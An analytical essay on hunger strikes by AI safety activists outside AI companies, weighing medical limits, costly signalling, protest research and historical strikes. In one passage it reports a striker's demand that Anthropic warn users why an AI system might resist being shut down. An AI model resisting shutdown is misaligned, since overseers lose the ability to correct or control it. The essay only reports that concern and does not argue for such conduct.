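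Journalists can unintentionally make it harder for a striker to stop. In Ferreira's headline, Callender "threatens to go 40+ days", which turned his remark about bad press into a threat. A man who reads that he has made a threat may feel bound to carry it out. Pho asked in a headline whether the AI safety movement was "ready for drastic measures", and mentioned in the article's summary a gap between how urgent the movement's members think the problem is and how far they are willing to go. That is a fair question for a local reporter to ask, but someone in despair could hear it as a dare.

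Good coverage would state accurately what would end the strike, say whether a doctor is seeing the striker, and describe the risks without counting down to his possible death. It would also report the end of the fast as carefully as the beginning. Newspapers covered the start of the 2025 strikes widely but wrote much less about the strikers' recovery, so readers learned far more about their courage than about the after-effects. Reporters who cover a suicide usually leave out the method and avoid presenting the death as an achievement, and they should do the same if a hunger striker ever dies.

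None of these people has to support the strike, and they are free to urge the striker to eat. The Department of Health tells prison staff to make every effort to persuade people to eat and drink, even though feeding them by force could be an assault. A friend has more freedom than a doctor to plead, argue and refuse to help, as long as she does not trick or threaten the striker.

### What a medical limit can and cannot do

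Davis quotes Callender as saying he will stop if his "health deteriorates beyond statistics" he has set. One advantage of this limit is that he chose it while he was well fed and thinking clearly. It also lets him stop without appearing to surrender, and lets his family and the people inside the building know that he does not plan to die.

But measurements can look normal when a striker is in danger. A starving person with an infection may have no fever, because his temperature can fall when it would normally rise. His blood may show normal potassium or phosphate when his body has very little left. Trazzi fainted after only a week, and a fall on a pavement can be serious whatever the blood tests show. The limit also doesn't reduce the risk of refeeding, which begins when the striker reaches the limit and starts eating again.

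A striker who sets a limit in advance has to obey it himself, weeks later and in a worse state. He may decide that the limit was too cautious, or that he can manage one more day because a journalist is coming tomorrow. If he still has mental capacity, he is entitled to change his mind, and a doctor may not force him to eat. But an independent doctor can at least tell him that he has reached his limit, which is harder to ignore than his own notes.

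A hunger striker's written limit is most useful if he can no longer decide for himself. Doctors who find him unconscious and have no instructions must work out what he would have wanted. If he has signed a statement that he does not intend to die and wants treatment, including food, once he reaches a certain point, they can start treatment at once without wondering whether they are overriding his protest.

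## What a hunger strike shows about the danger it protests against

A passer-by who sees a man on hunger strike outside Anthropic may conclude that he really believes AI could kill everyone, and also that it really could. A long fast is good evidence of his sincerity but very weak evidence of the danger. Admirers often treat his hunger as proof that he is right. Some critics see that it doesn't prove this, but wrongly dismiss him as a fraud.

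### How hunger can show sincerity

Anyone can say that AI is about to end the world. Some people who say it have books to sell, and sceptics often suspect AI executives of calling their products terrifyingly powerful to make them sound valuable. A listener with these suspicions needs a sign of sincerity that an insincere person would not bother to give.

The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in hiring. Every applicant promises to work hard, and the employer cannot tell who means it. *Explaining costly religious practices* (Brusse, Handfield and Zollman, 2022) gives the example of an applicant who finished a difficult degree while holding a full-time job. That is hard for anyone but much easier for a diligent person, so it is better evidence of diligence than a promise. It is a costly signal, an act that is evidence of sincerity or some other hidden quality because it would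 be too burdensome for someone who lacked that quality.

The signal works because sending it is more worthwhile for honest people than for dishonest ones, and it need not burden the honest ones much. Brusse and colleagues mention gang tattoos, which do a loyal member almost no harm but could get him killed if he tried to join another gang. Hunger probably hurts sincere and insincere strikers about equally, but someone who believes he is helping to prevent extinction has an extra reason to put up with it.

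Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day without food does any striker 20 points of harm. A striker who only wants attention gets 100 points of benefit from it in total, so the fast stops being worthwhile for him after five days. If he also believes he is doing 600 points of good, it stays worthwhile for 35 days. A two-week fast is therefore enough to show that a striker wants more than attention, and he doesn't need to risk his life to prove it.

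A longer fast shows that the striker will give up more for his cause, but not how sure he is of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could sensibly go hungry for two weeks to reduce it, and so could someone who puts it at 95%. Once a fast becomes life-threatening, despair also becomes a more plausible explanation for it, so the added risk to the striker can make his motives harder to interpret. These points are a good reply to the objection that a time-limited strike signals less than an open-ended one.

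A fast may also signal something else, such as loyalty to other radicals, as one commenter in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* suspected Reichstadter's did. Brusse and colleagues point out that putting money in a church collection could show commitment to the congregation even if nobody there believed in God. But Reichstadter had founded Stop AI himself, so he had little need to prove his loyalty to it. Shadrach had a more obvious selfish motive, since he openly wanted more subscribers, though there are easier ways to get them than going 18 days without food.

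### From sincerity to danger

Evidence should change your mind according to how much more likely you would be to see it if a claim were true than if it were false. The simplest way to calculate the change is to multiply your starting odds by that ratio. The numbers below are invented.

If you think a protester is as likely to be sincere as not before he fasts, the odds that he is sincere are 1 to 1. If a sincere person is 20 times as likely to fast as an insincere one, his fast raises those odds to 20 to 1, and your belief in his sincerity rises from 50% to about 95%.

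If you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the odds are 1 to 9. The fast would be only slightly more likely if the danger were real than if it weren't, because a man who has read alarming articles may be frightened whether or not they are correct. If it would be 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 1.2 to 9, and your estimate rises to about 12%.

| Claim | Belief before the fast | How many times as likely the fast is if the claim is true | Belief after the fast |
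|---|---|---|---|
| The striker is sincere | 50% | 20 | 95% |
| The danger is real | 10% | 1.2 | 12% |
| The danger is real | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| The danger is real | 10% | 5 | 36% |

The ratio can be as low as 1.2 even if the strikers are sincere, because among the world's billions of people, some will starve themselves for almost any cause. If 6 people in every billion would fast over AI when the danger is real, and 5 when it is not, the ratio is 1.2, and finding one of them is very weak evidence that the danger is real.

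The five strikers are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, because Trazzi followed Reichstadter and Sheremet followed Trazzi. If each of the five had reached his conclusion independently, you could multiply the odds by 1.2 five times, and your belief would rise from 10% to about 22%. When Waite asked whether more people might put their bodies or freedom on the line, Trazzi answered, "That's the goal." If he succeeds, the number of strikers will partly measure how well the movement recruits.

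### What would make a fast better evidence

Politicians face much the same problem when they try to learn from a protest. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Susanne Lohmann, 1993) models a leader who learns from the size of a protest movement. Protesting is a burden, and people have private information about whether a policy is good. Some extremists protest whatever their information tells them, to push the leader their way. Many moderates stay at home because they do not care enough about the outcome. The leader learns only from the moderates who think protesting is worth the trouble, so she subtracts the number of extremists she expected and changes the policy if enough protesters remain.

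In this model, an "extremist" is someone with a strong preference, violent or not. A leader would probably put Reichstadter in this group, since he had already blocked OpenAI's doors and would have been expected to protest again. The hardship of a hunger strike makes this worse because, although it keeps out insincere people, it also keeps out nearly all the moderates, from whose protest the leader would learn most. If 200 software engineers with no history of activism each gave up a lunch break to stand outside Anthropic, they would show much less personal commitment than Reichstadter did, but their protest might be better evidence of a problem.

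How much a protest shows also depends on what the protesters know. Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 and argued that they made public some of what people had hidden about the East German regime. Those protesters had lived under the regime, whereas a striker who has never worked on an advanced model relies mostly on what anyone can read.

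Expertise would raise the ratio somewhat. Trazzi had been an AI safety researcher, so he was better placed than most people to spot a bad argument for the danger. But his expertise counts whether or not he is on hunger strike, and he was relying on public information about DeepMind.

Inside knowledge could make a protest stronger evidence of danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and that Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the risk. The headline of Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also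 refers to fears inside the company. Coxon did not fast, but he had seen things that Reichstadter had not, and Hubinger could have contradicted him. His resignation is therefore better evidence of the danger than any of the five fasts, although he could still have misjudged what he saw.

Proof of sincerity is most useful when it comes from someone with special knowledge of the danger. Suppose an engineer says she has seen signs of serious danger at her company. If she is honest, there is a 50% chance she would say this when the danger is real and a 10% chance when it is not. If she is dishonest, the chance is 50% either way. A listener who starts out 10% sure of the danger and 50% sure of her honesty should become about 16% sure of the danger. If the listener were already 95% sure of her honesty, the same statement should make him about 32% sure. A hunger strike could give him that confidence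 in her honesty. A stranger with no special knowledge could prove his honesty completely and still have little evidence to report.

### Why people believe those who suffer

People do not usually work out odds when they meet a striker. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that we learn many of our beliefs from others and guard against liars by checking whether people act on what they say. He calls acts that pass this check credibility-enhancing displays. *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy* gives the example of solar panels, which people are more likely to install when those who recommend them have their own.

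Spence's theory explains what observers can infer about a person, and Henrich's explains how that person's belief spreads to them. A churchgoer who gives away money shows that she expects a reward in heaven, and the people watching may come to expect one too. Brusse and colleagues think one act can work in both ways. They cite a field study in Indonesia in which Singh and Henrich looked at how people judge religious leaders who practice strict self-denial and found support for both theories.

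This kind of learning helps people detect liars, but it doesn't help them judge whether an honest person is right. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes a study across several cultures in which parents' religious displays predicted supernatural belief better than anything else the researchers measured, including people's thinking style. Parents in different religions pass on beliefs that contradict one another, so many of the children must be learning something false from sincere parents.

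A hunger strike is also an odd example to set. The owner of solar panels is doing what he recommends, whereas the striker refuses food to urge Anthropic's staff to stop building more powerful AI. Sheremet and Coxon came closer to practising what they urge when Sheremet left his master's degree in AI and Coxon resigned.

### Experiments on protest and belief

An experiment by the psychologist Ronald Friedman suggests that personal sacrifice can make a danger seem more real. Reynolds (2024), in *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?*, reports that 303 psychology students in New York read a warning about deadly heat waves, supposedly by an environmental scientist. Some then read that police had arrested him for civil disobedience against fossil fuel companies, some that he had raised money for climate causes, and the rest only that he urged others to act. Those who read about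 the arrest thought the threat to human life was greater than the other two groups did, but they found his research no more credible and were no more likely to take action themselves. Most of the students were moderate or left-leaning, so they may have been easier to persuade.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), found less of an effect. It analysed answers from 2,856 Americans who had read a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. An environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, took part in some versions, only endorsed the protest in others, and was not mentioned in the rest. The team had expected people to oppose drilling most when Fraser took part, but the answers were about 44 times as likely if he made no difference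 as if this prediction was right. His presence also did not make readers donate more of a possible $100 prize to environmental groups.

It did not damage trust in environmental scientists, which had been the main worry about scientists who protest. Readers thought civil disobedience was much more radical than a march and supported the activists less, but their views on drilling were about the same in both cases. The two experiments do not directly conflict, because Friedman asked how dangerous people thought the threat was, while Dablander and colleagues asked about policy. A scientist's arrest can make someone think the threat is more dangerous without changing her view on oil drilling.

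Neither experiment involved hunger strikes, but Croco, Cunningham and Vincent (2023) studied them in *Protests and persuasion*, along with occupations, blockades and protests in which activists plan to be arrested. They asked American adults about a politically neutral group that used one of these tactics. Every tactic lowered approval of the group, but three of the four made people more likely to say that Congress should invite the group to a hearing and that the media should pay attention to it.

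### Whether a strike makes the cause look like a fringe one

The drop in approval somewhat supports the worry that a hunger strike will make fear of AI look like the obsession of a few odd people. The Monkey Cage's *Information Cascades and the Iranian Protests* (2009) draws a similar lesson from Lohmann's work. The harder it is to depict protesters as crazy extremists, the more likely moderates are to find their case convincing. Most people have never met anyone who gave up food for a cause, and they may find it easier to wonder what is wrong with the striker than to consider the dangers of AI.

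Critics sometimes support this worry with *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which found across six experiments that extreme protest reduced support for the movements that used it. In one, people read about an invented animal rights group that either marched peacefully or broke the law, for example by breaking into a laboratory that tests on animals. But the paper defines extreme protest as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, which doesn't describe a man sitting on a pavement. An earlier version, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, also counts acts that go strongly against social norms. Refusing food for weeks might well be one, but that version's examples are inflammatory rhetoric, blocked traffic and damaged property. The research is therefore better evidence against blocking the doors at OpenAI than against fasting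 outside Anthropic.

A strike can also tie the fear of AI to one group's policy. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, Reichstadter contrasts the permanent ban Stop AI wants with the position of Pause AI, which opposes building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. Someone who first hears about the danger from him may think that taking it seriously means supporting a permanent ban. Trazzi and Sheremet reduced this problem by asking for a conditional pause, which people with moderate views could support.

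### A strike does not explain itself

The writer who asked the 2025 strikers to stop also argued that the public needs to learn that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why, but that a hunger strike mainly shows that somebody is very scared. A passer-by may learn little else. In a photograph with Pho's article, Callender holds a sign next to the count of days that reads "Stop doing really stupid idea". The last three words have the same initials as recursive self-improvement, but only someone who already knows about it will get the joke.

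The usual reply is that people who see a man suffering on purpose will want to know why. A defender of Shadrach's fast argued online that it would not change company policy by itself but would draw attention to his reasons for fasting. This is plausible, and the findings of Croco and colleagues fit it fairly well, since a congressional hearing is a place to ask for reasons. But people may be curious about other things instead, and Shadrach's viewers asked mostly about his health.

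A hunger strike alone gives people no way to check whether the striker is right, so much depends on the reasons he can give when they ask. Trazzi could explain recursive self-improvement to a reporter in a few sentences. Callender's demand includes an explanation, because he wants Anthropic to warn users about why an AI system might resist being shut down. If Anthropic agreed, the reasons that his sign leaves out would appear in its products.

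### "If you really believed it, you would act differently"

People who fear AI are often told that they can't really mean it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* discusses one version of this taunt, the question of why millions of people are not in the streets if AI is so dangerous. The question has some force, because someone who expects everyone to die within ten years but keeps paying into a pension seems not to have absorbed his own forecast.

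The gap that Pho sees between the movement's urgency and its willingness to act comes partly from where its members work. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a movement that has mostly worked behind the scenes, with supporters in AI companies, governments and think tanks, and that began organising protests and hunger strikes only in the past two years or so. A civil servant drafting safety rules might lose her influence if she fasted outside Anthropic, however frightened she was. Others may share the strikers' fears but think that fasting does not work.

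A person who goes on hunger strike answers the taunt for himself. After 30 days, nobody can reasonably tell Reichstadter that he does not mean it. But people who do not fast have not shown that they are insincere. Suppose 1 in 1,000 sincere people would fast and 1 in 20,000 insincere people would, which gives the same ratio of 20 as before. Seeing someone not fast then lowers your belief in his sincerity only from 50% to 49.98%, because hardly anyone in either group fasts.

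Climate scientists have faced a similar taunt. According to Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists’ Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny*, the blogger Anthony Watts, who rejects mainstream climate science, published aerial photos of six scientists' homes and called the scientists hypocrites for having no solar panels. Three replied that they did have panels, which the photos did not show. The planet would have been warming just as fast even if all six had been hypocrites.

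In the interview on his sixteenth day, Reichstadter called it "a good question" why Eliezer Yudkowsky was not on hunger strike, and added that people can find many reasons not to do things. Yudkowsky has argued for about two decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and few people who have followed him that long doubt that he believes it. Those who disagree with him think his arguments are wrong, and a hunger strike would not improve those arguments.

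## What hunger strikes achieve

Whether a hunger strike is proportionate depends partly on how much good it is likely to do, and a sincere striker can still achieve nothing. Famous strikes are a poor guide to what a striker outside a company's office can expect, because they became famous when something unusual happened. People who argue about hunger strikes usually cite them anyway, with admirers mentioning Gandhi and sceptics mentioning the ten Irishmen who starved themselves to death in 1981.

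### How often the striker wins

In *Starving for change* (2008), Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm studied hunger strikes around the world from 1906 to 2004, using reports in the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. Most of the strikes were small and short, and the researchers judged the tactic "relatively successful" against governments. People tended to use it when they had little power and few other political opportunities. Yaemsanguansak's Thai-language review, *The Power of Hunger Strike* (2024), adds that more than seven in ten of these strikes took place in prisons.

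The phrase "relatively successful" is vague, but Magne Hagesæter's thesis *Achieving justice by starvation* sorts strikes reported in the media into four outcomes. Yaemsanguansak gives the approximate share of each outcome in the last years of the same period.

| Outcome | What happened | Share in the early 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | The striker stopped after the target met a demand | 30% |
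| Surrender | The striker stopped without getting anything | 50% |
| Forced end | Someone ended the strike against the striker's will | 15% |
| Death | The striker died | 5% |

Fewer than 20% of hunger strikes won a concession early in the twentieth century, when most ended by force or in death, compared with more than 50% in the late 1980s. Choosing which decade to cite can therefore make hunger strikes look either powerful or useless.

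According to Yaemsanguansak, hunger strikes are more likely to succeed when they make a narrow demand that the target can grant by itself than when they demand broad political change. Public support also helps, especially from well-known politicians or religious leaders. Researchers have not found that strikes with more participants win more concessions. Longer strikes don't win more often either, although the authorities are more likely to end them by force.

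The finding about length matters for Callender, who talks of going past 40 days, because it doesn't support the idea that each extra week improves a striker's chances. It doesn't prove that holding out is useless either, since the easiest strikes to win may end in the first week while the hopeless ones continue.

Scanlan took a more hopeful view of dangerous strikes in The Nation's 2013 article *Starving for Justice*. He said that no target wants a martyr, and that once a protest reaches that level "concessions are typically won". This fits the case of Kostas Sakkas, a Greek anarchist whom the state had held for two and a half years without trial. The government agreed to release him on bail two days after a doctor reported that he was in the final stage of life. But 6,000 people had marched through Athens for him and an opposition party had taken up his case, so the government had good reason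 to fear what would happen if he died.

Sakkas's supporters probably mattered as much as his hunger. Yaemsanguansak, drawing on work by Brian Denny, explains that a government weighs a striker's demand against the anger it expects from everyone else. It may prefer to compromise if it thinks the striker's death would start a riot, but it can wait if it thinks few people would notice. Denny found that strikers who got little publicity had a weak bargaining position even when some of them died.

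### Strikes that never reach the newspapers

Scanlan and Hagesæter could count only reported strikes, which can badly distort a success rate. Suppose 1,000 people go on hunger strike and 100 of them win something. If newspapers report half of the winners and a tenth of the losers, a researcher will find 50 successes and 90 failures. The success rate will look like 36%, when it is really 10%.

The error could also run the other way, because no newspaper will report the success of a prisoner who refuses three meals and gets his blanket back, but a prisoner's death may make headlines around the world. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the balance has probably changed over time. Some of the recorded rise in concessions after the 1950s may be due to a change in what editors found interesting.

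Michael Biggs, the sociologist who counted self-immolations, designed a project to avoid this problem. *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923* describes his plan to follow each prisoner separately through government records. A strike begins when the prisoner decides to refuse food and ends when the government offers a concession, such as release, or when the prisoner backs down or dies. Historians have written more about the six Irish republicans who died on hunger strike in those years than about all the other strikers, who Biggs estimates numbered 10,000 or more. In the vast majority of cases, either the prisoner or the government backed down.

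The Irish strikes of that period show how much the results of the same tactic can vary. They usually lasted a few days, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, and often ended in a compromise or a transfer to another prison. In April 1920, 65 men at Mountjoy prison in Dublin began a strike to demand treatment as prisoners of war. Workers held a general strike in support, and the government began releasing the prisoners after about ten days. Century Ireland, a history website, describes the hunger strike as a clear success. The largest strike, in 1923, involved 7,800 prisoners. They faced a new Irish government that had just won a civil war and was willing to let them starve, and their leaders called off the strike that November after two men had died.

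A success rate also doesn't show what caused the successes. If a prisoner stops eating in March and a court frees him in April, a researcher working from news reports will probably record a concession, though the judge may never have heard of the hunger strike.

Even a perfect count of prison hunger strikes would tell us little about what a strike outside Anthropic could achieve. *Hunger strikes, media and politics* (2016) argues that the tactic developed alongside the modern state and depends on a public that feels it cannot let a fellow citizen die. A prison governor has to answer to that public, but a company can point out that its critic is free to buy food.

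Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013) is sympathetic to the tactic but warns that starving on the doorstep of a chief executive with no connection to fasting will probably lead to jail or death "with no win". It argues that few people in the United States have a religious or family tradition that would teach them to take a fast seriously. The strikes that worked best were part of long campaigns with many supporters and strikers who were willing to die. Its American example of success is Mitch Snyder, who fasted for a homeless shelter in Washington and got President Reagan to promise a building on election night in 1984. The money to renovate it didn't come, and Snyder needed two more hunger strikes.

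None of the four strikes of 2025 is known to have ended in a concession, under Hagesæter's categories. This is fairly weak evidence that such strikes don't work, because even if each had the ordinary 30% chance of winning a concession, all four would fail about a quarter of the time. The categories also fit these strikes badly. Sheremet said in advance that he would go home within three weeks, so it would be odd to call it surrender when he did. The better reason to doubt that such strikes win concessions is that they lack what seems to have helped Sakkas and the men at Mountjoy.

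### The Irish strike of 1981

In 1981 republican prisoners in the Maze prison, near Belfast, wanted the British government to stop treating them as ordinary criminals. They made five demands: to wear their own clothes; to refuse prison work; to mix freely with one another; to have a visit, a letter and a parcel each week; and to get back the time off their sentences that they had lost by protesting. Forty prisoners had won similar treatment by a hunger strike in 1972, but the government had since withdrawn it.

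The strike began on 1 March. The men started at different times so that the pressure would last longer, and ten died before the rest ended the strike on 3 October. Waging Nonviolence reports that the government made no concessions, whereas *Hunger strikes*, an encyclopedia article, reports partial ones. The accounts differ mostly because they judge the outcome at different dates. The government had conceded nothing when the strike ended, but three days later it announced that prisoners could wear their own clothes, and over the next few years it granted most of their other demands.

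The strike had a larger effect on politics than on the uniforms. Bobby Sands, the first to die, had won a seat in the British Parliament while fasting, and 100,000 people came to his funeral. Padraig O'Malley, who has studied the strike at length, told The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2013), an American radio programme, that he would call it a success because of the worldwide attention it got. The strike also helped Sinn Féin, the republicans' political party, become a serious force in elections.

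Part of the British press nonetheless treated the strike as a victory for Margaret Thatcher, according to Statista's *The Troubles*. The deaths also brought new recruits to the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and led to more violence. In 1984 the IRA bombed the Conservative Party's conference in Brighton, partly in revenge for the strikers' deaths, and killed five people. Any account of the strike's achievements that includes the growth of Sinn Féin should also include this bombing.

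The 1981 Irish hunger strike shows that a strike can fail to win its demands and still persuade people, and supporters of the AI strikes sometimes cite it for that reason. But Bobby Sands had a large community behind him before he stopped eating, and many of its members already regarded the prisoners as their own soldiers. At most a few hundred people have come out in support of the AI strikers. Persuading people in 1981 also took ten deaths, which nobody in the AI safety movement should want to repeat.

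### Two climate strikes in Berlin

Two hunger strikes by climate activists in Germany are a closer comparison. The strikers were free to go home, and they wanted something from a politician. In one, a small group of young people set up camp near the parliament in Berlin on 30 August 2021. They wanted the three leading candidates for chancellor to hold a public conversation with them before the election on 26 September. The candidates offered private talks after the vote, and most of the group gave up over the next few weeks. The last two, Henning Jeschke and Lea Bonasera, eventually refused water as well. The day before the election, Olaf Scholz promised them a public conversation, and they ended their strike after 27 days.

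Scholz's party came first in the election, and he held the conversation that November, a few weeks before he became chancellor. It ended in disagreement. Jeschke and Bonasera then founded Last Generation, whose members began glueing themselves to roads a few months later and angered many drivers. The hunger strike led to a meeting and a movement whose later protests put much more of the burden on other people, but to no identifiable change in policy.

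In March 2024 an engineer named Wolfgang Metzeler-Kick began another fast in Berlin, and several people joined him. This time they wanted Scholz to declare publicly that the air already held far too much carbon dioxide and that climate change threatened the survival of civilisation. He refused and asked them to stop. Metzeler-Kick went without solid food for about three months, and the group gave up in June without getting the statement.

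The two Berlin strikes resemble the AI ones fairly closely. Reichstadter, like the 2021 group, wanted a meeting, and Trazzi, like Metzeler-Kick, wanted a leader to say a particular sentence in public. The Berlin strikes may have had different results because a meeting is a smaller thing to ask for, but the timing looks at least as important. Scholz gave way to the 2021 group the day before an election, while two people were refusing water within sight of the parliament. Amodei doesn't have to stand for election, and Reichstadter is not known to have got his meeting. Two strikes are too few to separate the effect of the demand from that of the timing.

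### The prisoners in Britain

It can be hard to say whether a hunger strike succeeded, as with the one by prisoners linked to Palestine Action that began in November 2025. The eight who took part were awaiting trial over break-ins and damage at sites including a factory of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. They demanded bail, a fair trial and an end to censorship of their letters. They also wanted the government to lift its ban on Palestine Action and close Elbit's sites in Britain.

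Ministers refused to negotiate. Most of those still refusing food stopped in mid-January 2026, one of them after 73 days. Their supporters declared victory because the government had just decided not to give Elbit a military training contract reportedly worth £2 billion.

This was good news for the strikers, but it was not one of their five demands, and governments have many reasons to choose one bidder over another. Before crediting the strike, an observer would want some sign that officials considered it when they compared the bids. People who have starved for ten weeks naturally look for a reason to stop that doesn't feel like defeat, but an observer should compare the result with the demands made on the first day.

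About 30,000 prisoners joined a hunger strike in California in 2013 to protest against long solitary confinement, among other things. It ended when two state legislators promised to hold hearings, which The Nation called "hardly a major victory". The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *California inmates hunger strike to improve prison conditions, 2013* scores the strike two out of ten. The database gives a campaign up to six points for achieving its demands, one for surviving and three for growing, and the strike got none of the six.

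Two years later, California settled a lawsuit and agreed to stop keeping prisoners in solitary confinement indefinitely merely because it thought they belonged to a gang. Some of the plaintiffs had also led the strike. The attention the strike drew may have helped them, but they had sued before it began, and it is hard to know whether the state would have settled on the same terms without the strike.

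### A prediction that the AI strikes would fail

The critic who asked the strikers of September 2025 to stop predicted that the strikes would not work. A hunger strike can be very powerful, the critic wrote, when it has a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who will either give in or look like a villain. The critic argued that the AI strikes did not meet that standard because no company was likely to change its plans for a few outsiders. The critic added that the American press rarely gives hunger strikes much coverage, and that any attention the strikers did get would be more likely to make their views look marginal than to bring them into the mainstream.

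Trazzi replied from outside DeepMind that most of the criticism applied to Reichstadter and not to him, and the critic agreed. He had given three interviews in the previous 24 hours and believed the London strike was doing more good than harm. Since both strikes had only just begun, he offered to discuss it again at the end of the year.

The critic asked Trazzi to post predictions in advance. This was a good idea, because "net positive" is almost impossible to check without them. He could have predicted, for example, that five DeepMind employees would sign a letter by December, or that Hassabis would mention the strike. The critic did name one result that would partly change their mind, a piece with a good message going viral in the United States.

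A third person in the discussion thought the critic and many others were too confident. This commenter had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, although people often insist they are useless or harmful. The commenter was very unsure about hunger strikes, because they differ enough from marches that the evidence might not apply, but saw not even a moderate reason to believe that they don't help.

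The commenter was right about the level of confidence. Nobody has run a good study of small hunger strikes by free people against private companies, and the figures from prisons can't substitute for one. Even so, a person who is going to harm himself and frighten his family needs some positive reason to expect a benefit. The lack of proof that a fast fails isn't enough, because the same reasoning would justify many pointless kinds of suffering. The critic also accepted that large movements can succeed through protest, so the two didn't really disagree about the evidence on marches.

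### What the AI strikes can take credit for

The clearest result is publicity. The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News all covered the London strike, in addition to the reports in Business Insider. That is a good deal of attention for a protest by two men, and it counts against the view that the press would ignore them. It is less clear whether the coverage met the critic's own test, because a report in The Verge, an American outlet, is not the same as a story that spreads across the country.

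People in the discussion also disagreed about how valuable attention is. One thought that any attention to AI risk was useful as long as it was not completely hostile. The critic replied that cranks get public attention too, and that people worried about AI should make use of having sound arguments, which sets them apart from cranks. Another commenter accepted that the strike had worked as a publicity stunt but disliked its effect on the movement, because it made Stop AI's more radical position more prominent.

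By one account, Trazzi's strike led to conversations with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and a well-known researcher there who was vaguely sympathetic. One commenter, who had expected less, thought better of the strike because of this. A critic was unimpressed, since some people at DeepMind were already extremely worried about AI and would naturally be kind to a protester who agreed with them. The value of the conversations depends on what the employees did differently afterwards. They might have raised the strike with colleagues who disagreed, which would be worth something, but nobody has reported that any of them refused a project or resigned because of it.

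The recruits are easier to trace, since Trazzi followed Reichstadter and Sheremet followed Trazzi. The strikes also led to a documentary, which Trazzi made after they had all started eating again. He described it as the best reply he could give to the critic, in keeping with his offer to look back later in the year. The film is a useful record of what he thinks the strike achieved, but because he made it about his own protest, it can hardly settle whether the protest did more good than harm.

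In March 2026 his new group, Stop the AI Race, brought nearly 200 people to Anthropic's headquarters. They demanded that Amodei publicly commit to pausing AI development, and then marched on OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Futurism reports that the protesters included Reichstadter, researchers, former technology workers and members of other groups such as Pause AI and QuitGPT. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

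The rally is probably the best evidence that the 2025 hunger strikes achieved something. Two of the strikers helped turn a protest by a handful of people into one of 200. But not all 200 necessarily came because of the hunger strikes. Several of the groups had their own members, AI was much more in the news by then, and Trazzi already knew how to reach an audience. He might have organised a rally anyway. If the fast made him a little better known and more committed, it deserves some of the credit.

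The strikes would score almost nothing for achieving their demands on the Global Nonviolent Action Database's scale. Nearly all of their points would come from survival and growth. Futurism is right that Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike did not pause the development of Claude, but pausing development is a very demanding test for one protest, as stopping a war would be for a single march.

Later strikes may also bring in fewer people than the first ones. Yaemsanguansak notes that when strikes about similar issues follow one another, the later ones tend to get less attention. Reporters also run out of things to say while a striker's condition stays the same. Callender has the advantage that Anthropic could meet his demand by itself, but he can't count on attracting the curiosity that Reichstadter and Trazzi did.

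### What Hassabis said at Davos

In January 2026, about four and a half months after Trazzi began his fast, Hassabis gave an answer that sounded a lot like what Trazzi had wanted. Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed him at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She asked whether he would advocate a pause in the development of bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the writer Robert Wright's newsletter.

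Like Trazzi's conditional pledge, the question depended on what everyone else does, and it covered development as well as releases. Somebody who had gone on hunger strike for that pledge might understandably feel that he had heard it.

Hassabis, though, said only what he would advocate, and a chief executive can advocate a pause without promising that his company will take part. He also set a much harder condition than Trazzi, whose condition was agreement among the major companies, including the Chinese ones. Hassabis wanted agreement among countries too. He said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards, and remarked that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

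Hassabis came close to meeting the demand in words but made no pledge on behalf of DeepMind. Wright, who reports that AI safety advocates applauded the answer online, thought it was fairly easy to say because nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. The critic had made the same point about Trazzi's demand in September. The critic said such a statement would help by making DeepMind's position known but would commit the company to little, since the others were unlikely to stop unless the American government made them. The critic would have preferred Trazzi to ask DeepMind to call on the government to stop everyone.

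It is harder to tell whether the hunger strike had anything to do with his answer. Hassabis said that he was already on record about what he would like to see, and that he had always dreamed of the best scientists working through the last steps together, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries share. He had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, two years before Trazzi began the hunger strike outside his office. Given these views, he might well have said yes to Chang without the hunger strike.

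Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the strike made Hassabis more willing to support a pause in public, and that he was certain to say yes if it did and 80% likely to if it didn't. Hearing him say yes should then raise your estimate only to about 24%. These numbers are invented, but the more likely he was to say yes anyway, the weaker his answer is as evidence that the strike influenced him.

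The strike may have influenced the question instead. Chang's wording is close to Trazzi's, and journalists had covered his demand widely. If she or a producer asked Hassabis the question because they had read about the demand, the strike did something quite valuable by getting a powerful man to answer it in front of the world's business press. But "what if everyone else stopped?" is also the obvious question for an executive who says he can't stop alone. Chang could settle this by saying where she got the question.

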